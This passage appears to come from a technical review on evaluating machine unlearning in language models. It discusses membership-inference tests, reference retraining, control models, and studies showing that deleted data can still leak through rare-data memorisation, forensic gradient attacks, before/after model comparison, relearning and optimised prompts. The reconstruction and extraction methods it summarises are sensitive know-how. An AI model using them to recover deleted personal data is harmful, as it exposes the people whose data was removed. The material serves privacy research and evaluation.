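Gulati and Wunder suspected that the comparison texts were the problem. BookMIA's labels concern pretraining and its two groups come from different books, whereas the test is supposed to measure only the effect of fine-tuning. They replaced the label-0 texts with 300 unused label-1 texts and left the Qwen models unchanged. The retrained model's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523 ± 0.025. This is strong evidence that the comparison texts caused the failure with Qwen. But they devised the replacement after seeing the failure and did not try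 it with Llama, where the AUC was even further from 0.5.

The bag-of-words test described earlier would have revealed the problem, but testing the pretrained model would not have. Before fine-tuning, the AUC between the two labels was about 0.460 on BookMIA and 0.463 on ArxivMIA, so the two benchmarks looked equally suitable until the models had trained on the retained texts. This check presumably used the raw loss, because every text would tie at 1 under the ratio score.

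### The meaning of an AUC of 0.122

Gulati and Wunder do not state the direction of their AUC, so 0.122 could mean that the retrained model appeared to have learned the forget set better than the comparison texts, or worse. Their score is lower for texts the model has learned better. If the AUC is the probability that a forget-set text scores higher than a comparison text, the forget-set text had the lower score in about 88% of pairs. The retrained model would then appear to have memorized texts that were not in its fine-tuning data. In the direction used for the forget-against-holdout AUC in earlier sections, the result would be 0.878.

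This reading is more plausible. The retained texts came from the same pool as the forget set, so fine-tuning on them should have made the forget set easier to predict than texts from other books. There is no obvious reason it would have helped the label-0 texts more.

It is less clear what the model learned from the retained texts. The forget and retain sets may have contained excerpts from the same books. A random split would then put pages of the same novel in both sets, and a model trained on the retained pages would learn the characters' names, the setting and the author's style. This explanation is a conjecture that Gulati and Wunder do not propose, but it fits their results. Unused excerpts from the same pool would benefit in the same way, and research abstracts would benefit less because they mostly describe separate papers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are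 Inconclusive* (2025) makes the general point that fine-tuning on retained data alone may teach a model about the forget set.

The formatting differences between BookMIA's two groups could also explain these results, because a model could learn the label-1 group's formatting from any book in that group. An evaluator could test the two explanations by splitting BookMIA by book, so that no book appears in both the forget and retain sets. If the retrained AUC then moved close to 0.5, shared books would be the likely cause of the original results. If it stayed near 0.122, formatting or some other difference between the groups would be more likely.

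Text length may have made the gap look larger. Every BookMIA text reached the limit of 512 tokens, while the ArxivMIA texts averaged 214 Llama tokens. Averaging the loss over more tokens reduces random variation between texts, so the same average difference between two groups gives a more extreme AUC. Gulati and Wunder caution that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the corpus, the comparison texts and the truncation, because all three changed together.

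### Loss changes without deletion

Even with a good comparison set, the loss on the forget set can rise for reasons unrelated to deletion. Gulati and Wunder measure each change as a fraction of the change that exact retraining produces, which they call the targeted shift fraction. For a set of texts P (either the forget set F or the retain set R):

shift(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] / [L(retrained; F) − L(fine-tuned; F)]

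On the forget set, 0 means that the average loss has not changed since fine-tuning, and 1 means that it has risen as much as under retraining. Both sets use the same denominator because retraining may hardly change the loss on retained texts, and dividing by a number near zero would give a meaningless result.

They then made three kinds of control model. The first was made by repeating the original fine-tuning, including the forget set, with different randomness. The second is the fine-tuned model trained further on 200 new texts, as a company might do in a routine update. The third is the retrained model with the same update. The table shows the average shift on the forget set.

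| Model | Forget set deleted? | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Fine-tuned, then updated | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained, then updated | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Repeating the fine-tuning barely changed the average, so chance variation between runs cannot explain much of the retraining shift. The routine update, which involved no deletion, produced 13% of that shift on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA, probably because the model fit the earlier texts less closely as it learned new ones.

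When applied to the retrained model, the same update lowered the loss on the forget set, probably because the new texts taught that model more about this type of text. The update therefore moved the two models closer together. The distance between them shrank by 22% on ArxivMIA, from 1.000 to 0.779 (0.911 − 0.132), and by 12% on BookMIA. An evaluator who tests a checkpoint some months after a deletion should give the retrained model the same updates that the checkpoint received. Otherwise, part of the apparent forgetting will come from those updates.

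### Three tests on the same checkpoint

An attack can fail on a model for at least two reasons other than selective forgetting. Model-wide drift can weaken the model's fit to all its fine-tuning texts, including those it should keep. Outright damage can make its predictions so poor that trained and untrained texts look alike. Gulati and Wunder therefore require each checkpoint to pass three tests:

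- Membership: the forget-against-holdout AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Targeted shift: the shift is at least 0.50 on the forget set and between −0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set.
- Utility: perplexity is at most 1.10 times that of the fine-tuned model, both on retained texts and on held-out test texts.

The run must also finish without a numerical failure or a batch loss above 20. A checkpoint automatically fails the targeted-shift test if the retraining shift in the denominator is smaller than 0.001. An unlearning setting passes if its checkpoints pass every test on all three seeds, fails if they do so on none of the seeds, and is otherwise inconclusive. Averages across seeds are not used, because no real model has the average result.

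An invented example shows how the tests work together. The fine-tuned model has an average loss of 2.00 on the forget and retain sets and 2.70 on the holdout set. Retraining raises the forget-set loss to 2.70 and changes nothing else. The AUCs are based on raw losses with an assumed standard deviation of 0.3, and the holdout texts are also the test texts.

| Checkpoint | Forget loss | Retain loss | Holdout loss | AUC | Shift on forget set | Shift on retain set | Highest perplexity ratio |
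|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little unlearning | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Model-wide drift | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Damage | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 20.1 |
| Selective forgetting | 2.68 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.03 |

The checkpoints with drift and with selective forgetting have the same losses on the forget and holdout sets, so no attack based on those losses alone can tell them apart. Only the retained texts show that the drifting model has forgotten everything it learned in fine-tuning. The damaged model has the best AUC of the four but the worst results on every other measure.

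The membership test is stricter than the targeted-shift test here. The checkpoint with too little unlearning passes the targeted-shift test at 0.57 but fails the membership test by a wide margin. If the holdout loss stays at 2.70, the forget-set loss has to rise to about 2.65 for the AUC to fall to 0.55. That rise is 92% of the retraining shift, so the 50% minimum in the targeted-shift test has little effect here.

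In this example, the utility test is stricter on retained texts than the shift limit of 0.20, which would allow perplexity to rise by 15%. The shift limit becomes the stricter test when the model had memorised the forget set only weakly. If retraining raises the forget-set loss by just 0.20, an 8% rise in retained perplexity passes the utility test but is a shift of 0.38, nearly twice the limit.

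### Results for three unlearning methods

On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining passed all the tests on all three seeds. Gulati and Wunder also tried gradient ascent alternating with training on retained texts, NPO combined with training on retained texts, and SCRUB, with up to 100 updates per run. No configuration of these methods passed all the tests. Gradient ascent changed the model too little when weak and damaged it when strong.

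An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would miss the damage that gradient ascent did to the model. Of seven strength settings on ArxivMIA, four had an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, and all four failed the utility test. The average perplexity on retained texts rose 12.7-fold at the least harmful of these four settings and 49-million-fold at the most harmful. Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about that number, so the predictions at the most harmful setting were far worse than random guessing.

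Gulati and Wunder also tried a gentler setting after seeing these results. Its averages across the three seeds met the thresholds for targeted shift and utility, but only one of the three checkpoints met both, and none passed the membership test.

The original BookMIA comparison could not be used to judge methods because exact retraining had failed it. Strong gradient ascent on Qwen made the model collapse on two of the three seeds and lowered its utility too far on all three. Yet with the replacement texts, its AUC was 0.501, compared with 0.523 for exact retraining, so it looks better than the retrained model when judged by distance from 0.5.

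### Limits of the evidence

These results cover two small models, two collections of text and a limited set of configurations. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned with QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains only small added matrices called adapters. Training all the weights could change both the memorisation and the damage. Given these limits, Gulati and Wunder do not conclude that the three methods fail in general.

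The retrained model is also an imperfect reference, because it trained for 150 optimiser steps and the fine-tuned model trained for 186. Both runs had six epochs, but the retain set is smaller than the full set. Part of the measured retraining shift may therefore come from the shorter training rather than the missing texts. Gulati and Wunder suggest matching the number of steps in future work.

The thresholds are judgment calls, and the membership range is rather narrow for a test of this size. With 200 forget-set texts and 300 comparison texts, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.026. A method that reproduced the retrained Qwen model on ArxivMIA, with a true AUC of 0.473, would fall below 0.45 on about one seed in five from sampling error alone, so it would often fail to pass on all three seeds. This does not change the verdict on the methods in the study, many of which failed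 by very large margins, but it could matter for a better method.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* uses a different criterion for its retrained model. It resamples the test questions 1,000 times and checks whether the 95% interval for the AUC contains 0.5, which it did for all three model sizes. This accounts for sampling error, but a small test has a wide interval that will contain 0.5 even if the comparison is poor. The interval also shows only how the result varies with the choice of questions, not how it would vary if the model were retrained. A stricter criterion would require the whole interval to lie within a range such as 0.45 to 0.55.

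A single retrained model is even less reliable as a reference for one text. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) taught models invented facts, then retrained reference models without the facts to be forgotten. Rebuilding the reference from independent draws shifted the results for individual facts by as much as 0.93 in log-probability at the 90th percentile, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Gulati and Wunder's repeated fine-tuning shows that such differences largely cancel in an average over hundreds of texts, but they could easily mislead someone checking whether a model has forgotten one document.

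Dorna and colleagues tested the measures on a larger group of models. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on information about invented authors, presented in various forms, and 30 on similar material without that information. They then measured how well each score distinguished the two groups. The AUC, which here compares models instead of texts, was 0.93 for the loss and Min-K% attacks, 0.92 for zlib and 0.81 for Min-K%++. The result supports using these attacks to detect training on a set of texts. It does not show how they respond to partial unlearning or damage, because each of the 60 models had either learned the information or never seen it.

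### The cost of a retrained reference

Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a developer who can retrain a model for a particular deletion request can release that model and has no need for approximate unlearning. They propose using a few retraining runs to check the measure, then using the measure to evaluate methods that take less compute, so that developers do not have to retrain for every request.

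The reply is sound for choosing an unlearning method. A developer can retrain for a few representative requests, find a method that passes, and use it for later requests. The developer can also use one retrained model to test every checkpoint in a run and every method applied to the same forget set. Dorna and colleagues, for example, ran 27 trials for each of eight methods on one benchmark. They considered tuning on attack-based measures impractical because these require a retrained model and a matched holdout set, but they could have used a single retrained model for all 216 trials.

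The reply is weaker for certifying an individual deletion. The formula for targeted shift contains the retrained model's loss on the specific forget set, so a new request needs either another retraining run or an estimate from earlier ones. The comparison may also stop being valid. For example, if the developer checked it with randomly chosen articles and a publisher then withdraws all its political reporting, the earlier runs provide little basis for predicting the AUC.

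For fine-tuning on a small collection, retraining can take less compute than unlearning. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) reports that one retraining run on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs took 14.7 GPU-hours, compared with 18.0 for the paper's own unlearning method. Saving compute is therefore a poor reason to omit the retrained reference model on benchmarks of this size.

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) considers models fine-tuned on private data and looks for a measure that works without a retrained model, on the grounds that evaluators typically cannot get one. This is true of an outside auditor or a person whose data a company has deleted. But the company has the base model and the retained data, so an auditor could ask it to produce the retrained model.

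### When retraining is impossible

Retraining a large model from scratch to test the removal of a few pretraining documents is out of the question for most evaluators. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends choosing the best available substitute and stating what it does and does not approximate. It suggests three:

- repeating only the training stage that contained the forget set;
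- retraining smaller models with and without it;
- using the latest checkpoint from before the model trained on it.

The first option works well when the forget texts were added during fine-tuning, as in Gulati and Wunder's study, but helps little if they were spread throughout pretraining. Retraining smaller models is affordable, but a mismatch between the forget and comparison texts may affect them less, as it did in the Wikipedia experiment by Duan and colleagues. A target AUC from a small model could therefore be wrong for a large one. If retraining at several sizes shows a steady trend, the evaluator can at least estimate the direction of the error.

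An earlier checkpoint comes from the same run and needs no extra training if the developer saved it, but it lacks everything the model learned later. On BookMIA, the AUC was 0.460 for the pretrained model and 0.122 for the retrained Llama model, so the pretrained model's AUC would have been a very poor estimate of the AUC after successful deletion.

Texts planted at random before pretraining are a better reference, because those left out of the training data show how the others should behave after deletion. An evaluator without planted texts can still check the comparison texts, without retraining, by using a mock forget set. These are texts from the same source as the deleted ones that the model never trained on, such as articles the publisher had not released. The evaluator runs the attack on the mock forget set and the holdout set at every checkpoint. If the AUC at a checkpoint is 0.65,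 the two sources differ by that much without any memorisation, so an AUC of 0.65 for the real forget set would not be evidence that deletion had failed. The model's drift and damage affect results on the mock set as they do on the real one, so the check remains useful throughout an unlearning run, though utility still needs a separate test.

The mock texts have to resemble the deleted ones both in source and in how much other documents repeat their content. After a widely read article is deleted, the training data may still contain quotations, summaries and replies, which an unpublished article doesn't have. A model retrained without the original would then still predict it better than the mock texts, and the evaluator could mistake what the model learned from these other documents for a failure to delete the article.

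## What remains when the attack fails

If the comparison texts pass these checks and the attack's AUC is 0.50 on both the unlearned checkpoint and the retrained model, then the attack's score, averaged over all pairs of texts, does not separate the forget set from the holdout set. A few unusual texts may still be exposed, and later deletions may expose others. The model may also show traces of the unlearning itself, or relearn the deleted texts quickly enough to suggest it retained some of their content.

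### Rare personal details

A random forget set seldom contains unusual data. In the Enron collection of company emails, Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, appears once. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that random selection therefore misses the data that models tend to memorise most strongly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 Enron emails and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then unlearned one of three forget sets, each 1% of the training data:

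- Random: emails drawn at random.
- Canary: the same emails with every area code changed to 484 before fine-tuning.
- Minority: real emails with the rarest area codes.

The random and canary emails differ only in the area code. Both share a retrained model because the remaining training data is the same, so any difference in leakage must come from the area code. The table shows PrivLeak for GPT-2 under the loss attack, where positive values mean under-unlearning.

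| Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

Retraining only the last layers looks successful on random emails. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.50 for every set, the three values in that row correspond to AUCs of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.56. Under Gulati and Wunder's range of 0.45 to 0.55, the method would pass on the random emails and fail on the minority ones.

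Wei and colleagues summarise their results as at least 20% more leakage for rare data, measured as a relative increase in PrivLeak. This holds for most, but not all, combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. After gradient ascent on GPT-2, for example, leakage measured by the zlib attack was only 7% higher for minority emails than for random ones. On Llama-2 7B, gradient ascent overshot on all three sets, and most on the random emails.

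Without any unlearning, canaries leak 49% more than random emails, and after SCRUB they leak 50% more. SCRUB therefore seems to leave these rare emails more exposed mainly because the model had already memorised them more strongly.

All 100 canaries for GPT-2 share the area code 484, so the code is no longer rare in the training data and occurs almost exclusively in the forget set. The model can learn the code from the group as a whole, so part of the extra leakage may reflect this shared detail instead of stronger memorisation of each email. The minority emails avoid this artificial repetition, but they may differ from random emails in more than their area codes. Wei and colleagues recommend testing all three sets and reporting the worst result.

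### Texts exposed by other deletions

Whether an attack fails on a text also depends on what else is in the training data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, trained 200,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to find the 5,000 of 50,000 images that were easiest to identify as members. They then removed those images and trained new classifiers on the rest. The table gives the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

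| Training data | Images attacked | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 images | The 45,000 least exposed | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

When Carlini and colleagues removed the most exposed images from the training set, the remaining images became about six times as easy to identify. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller training set does not explain the increase. Spare capacity in the model does not explain it either, because the effect persisted when they replaced the removed images with 5,000 mislabelled images from another dataset.

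Their explanation is that very unusual images hide similar but slightly less unusual ones, which stand out once the very unusual ones are removed. The effect is local. Removing just ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on one other image from 66% to 81%.

These classifiers were trained from scratch without the removed images, so approximate unlearning did not cause the effect. The effect means that an attack result applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on. If a company ignores a deletion request because the attack already fails on that text, other people's deletions may later make the attack succeed on it.

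Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found related effects in language models. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on it. They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training, gave each checkpoint 25,000 snippets of web text as prompts, and searched its output for the addresses.

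Borkar and colleagues found that a model did not produce some addresses at the first checkpoint after training on them but did produce them at a later one, although it had not seen them again. This delayed memorisation accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they observed. Text that shared a name with the address usually triggered it. When they removed such text and repeated that stretch of training, the model produced only 10 of the 177 affected addresses.

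They also report that retraining without some people's addresses can cause a model to memorise other people's. The tests can miss an address that a different prompt would have extracted, so they show when an address became easy to extract, not when the model first stored it. Even so, a failed attack at one checkpoint is poor evidence about the next if training continues between them.

### Marks left by the deletion

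An attacker who can't recover a fact from a model may still be able to detect that the fact was unlearned. U-LiRA tests for this by simulating many deletions. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) used a different test, called FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks). They made Llama-2 7B unlearn the answer to a single question about an invented author or a real public figure. The attacker then had to pick that question out of five without seeing its original answer.

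The table shows how often the attacker's first choice was correct across 101 unlearned models, with candidate questions drawn from all topics. A gradient measures how strongly training on a text would change the model's weights.

| Information used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% |
| Change in loss since before unlearning | 49.3% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
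| Gradient in the adapter relative to the other weights | 99.0% |

The loss attack did no better than guessing, but the target question could be identified from the weights almost every time. With 1,000 candidate questions instead of five, the strongest attack was still right 98% of the time. Deepak and colleagues suggest that unlearning creates a sharp local bump in the model's loss around the target question. A loss attack could miss this bump because the loss there may still be lower than on a harder question, but the gradient reflects the bump's steepness. Before unlearning, the target questions had about the same curvature as the others, so the bump seems to come from the unlearning.

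The 99% figure depends on favourable conditions. The attacker needs the model's weights, with the adapter used for unlearning still separate from the rest. The figure fell to 32.7% when the attack used only gradients in the other weights. The main experiments also used only one unlearning method, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and ran it for 600 epochs on a single question and answer. Removing a large collection in a few epochs might leave fainter traces of each text, although the attack's confidence increased when the model unlearned up to 20 pairs on the same topic.

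An attacker who identifies the unlearned question still doesn't have its answer. But if the question is whether a named person has a criminal conviction, learning that someone had it removed already reveals something about that person.

### Comparing models from before and after

The change in loss was far more informative than the loss itself because it corrects for each question's difficulty. Calculating the change requires the model from before unlearning, which is one of the checkpoints an evaluator saves.

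*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reported that unlearning could reveal more about the removed texts and expose them to membership inference and reconstruction. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) later found that attacks comparing the original and unlearned models outperformed ordinary membership attacks on the original model. Its image experiments used retraining as the deletion method, so the advantage did not depend on a poor approximation.

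In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) recovered the wording of deleted texts after exact retraining. They assumed the attacker knew the first half of each text and had either the models from before and after deletion or their saved predictions. The table shows how often the attacker exactly reproduced the second half of news articles from the MUSE benchmark.

| Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
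|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

The retrained model shows which continuations are predictable from the remaining data. The difference between its predictions and the old model's therefore suggests what the deleted texts had added. On simulated patient records, exact recovery rose from 14% with the old model alone to 21% with both models, and was zero with the retrained model alone.

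The new model alone revealed almost nothing and had no residual memorisation as defined here, so these results do not show that retraining failed. The old model alone was already a serious leak, and access to both models made the leak worse. The increase was smaller after more epochs of fine-tuning, when the old model could reproduce more of the text by itself.

As a defence, Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, which reduced recovery only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates helped more, but noise strong enough to bring recovery close to that of the old model alone left performance on retained texts barely better than before fine-tuning.

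An AUC computed on the final checkpoint cannot measure this risk, because the risk comes from having two models. A developer who saves a series of checkpoints to test unlearning also keeps models that still retain information from the forget set. Restricting access to the series and deleting it after the evaluation reduce the risk. If a model's weights are public, other people may already have the earlier version, and the developer cannot recall it.

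### Knowledge that returns with further training

Further training can reveal differences that don't appear in a model's current outputs. In *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) briefly trained image classifiers on retained images after unlearning. The classifiers' accuracy could then rise more on the unlearned images than on test images, although the extra training included neither. For individual images, combining this step with LiRA produced an attack up to 1.12 times as accurate as earlier ones. For entire unlearned classes, a related test of how quickly the model relearned the class was up to 1.90 times as accurate.

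Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect on individual images to incomplete training. The unlearned model's outputs roughly match those of a retrained model, but the unlearned model has not settled into a stable state, and further training moves it back towards low losses on the deleted images. The experiments cover image models only, and the gain on individual images is modest. An attack that was right 60% of the time, for example, would be right at most 67%.

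Larger recoveries have appeared in language models. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites a case in which unlearning reduced accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five retained examples then raised it to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly contain the answers to all the questions, so unlearning seems to have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

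The paper nevertheless warns that further training may teach the model new ways to answer correctly. Its evidence comes from Phi-1.5, which was released before the benchmark of invented authors existed and so could not have known about them. Training it on questions about some of these authors significantly improved its accuracy on questions about the others. The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model guess the right answer. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, an evaluator could mistake the new learning for knowledge that had survived unlearning.

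As with routine updates, the remedy is to give the retrained model the same further training. In this hypothetical example, both models start with the same average losses, so a loss-based attack detects no difference between them. They then train briefly on the same retained articles.

| Model | Texts | Loss before | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Forget set | 2.70 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
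| Unlearned | Holdout set | 2.70 | 2.60 | 0.10 |
| Retrained | Forget set | 2.70 | 2.60 | 0.10 |
| Retrained | Holdout set | 2.70 | 2.60 | 0.10 |

The retrained model shows that the new training accounts for about 0.10 of the fall in loss on the forget set. The remaining 0.30 suggests that the unlearned model had kept some information from that set. If the retrained model's loss on the forget set had also fallen to 2.30, new learning could explain the whole change. If instead the unlearned model's holdout loss had fallen to 2.30, the likely cause would be a general recovery from damage.

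Prompts can introduce answers too. In another experiment in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, the researchers overfitted a model on the biology test and used it to optimise a string of text to put before each question. The same string raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not been overfitted on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. Recovery can also depend on the form of the answer. One optimised prompt gave 53.9% accuracy when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

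### Losses on similar wordings

An evaluator can also look for traces of a text without training the model further, by changing the text slightly. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) made 15 variations of each text by replacing some tokens with similar ones, then measured how the model's loss changed between them. They trained a small classifier on these measurements to classify texts as forgotten, retained or holdout.

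The classifier separated forgotten texts from all the others with an average AUC of 0.81 across the tests, compared with 0.49 for the loss on the original text and 0.64 for zlib. Paraphrasing the texts first reduced the classifier's AUC to 0.72. Results varied widely between tests, and the AUC was only between 0.54 and 0.59 on one set of questions about invented authors and on the Harry Potter books in MUSE.

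It is hard to tell how much of this success reflects memorisation. The classifier learned from labelled examples, and some of its measurements use a separate text encoder, so it could have learned differences between the groups of texts themselves. The benchmark with the highest AUCs had no holdout set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test questions instead. They did not run the method on a retrained model, so they cannot rule out that the classifier relied on such differences.

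The loss around forgotten texts was unusually flat in these experiments, whereas Deepak and colleagues found it unusually sharp. The results may not conflict, because the two groups used different unlearning methods and different main measurements. One measurement varies the words, while the other calculates how the loss responds to changes in the weights. But neither flatness nor sharpness is a universal sign of unlearning.

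### What a failed attack rules out

A negative result can depend heavily on the choice of attack. In the study by Wei and colleagues, GPT-2 had a PrivLeak on random emails of 0.052 under the zlib attack and 0.300 under Min-K% before any unlearning. With a retrained AUC of 0.50, these values correspond to AUCs of 0.53 and 0.65. An evaluator who used only zlib and accepted any AUC from 0.45 to 0.55 would have approved a model that had unlearned nothing.

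If the comparison is valid, an attack that succeeds by more than sampling error is evidence of a trace, although the trace may be a mark left by the deletion rather than the text's content. A failed attack is evidence only against traces that the same attack could have detected with the access it had.

How strict that limit is depends on the attack's power, which the evaluator can check on the fine-tuned model before unlearning. If the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the unlearned model no longer shows a signal that the attack could detect well. A fall from 0.53 to 0.50 is almost no evidence of unlearning, because the attack could barely detect the texts even before unlearning.
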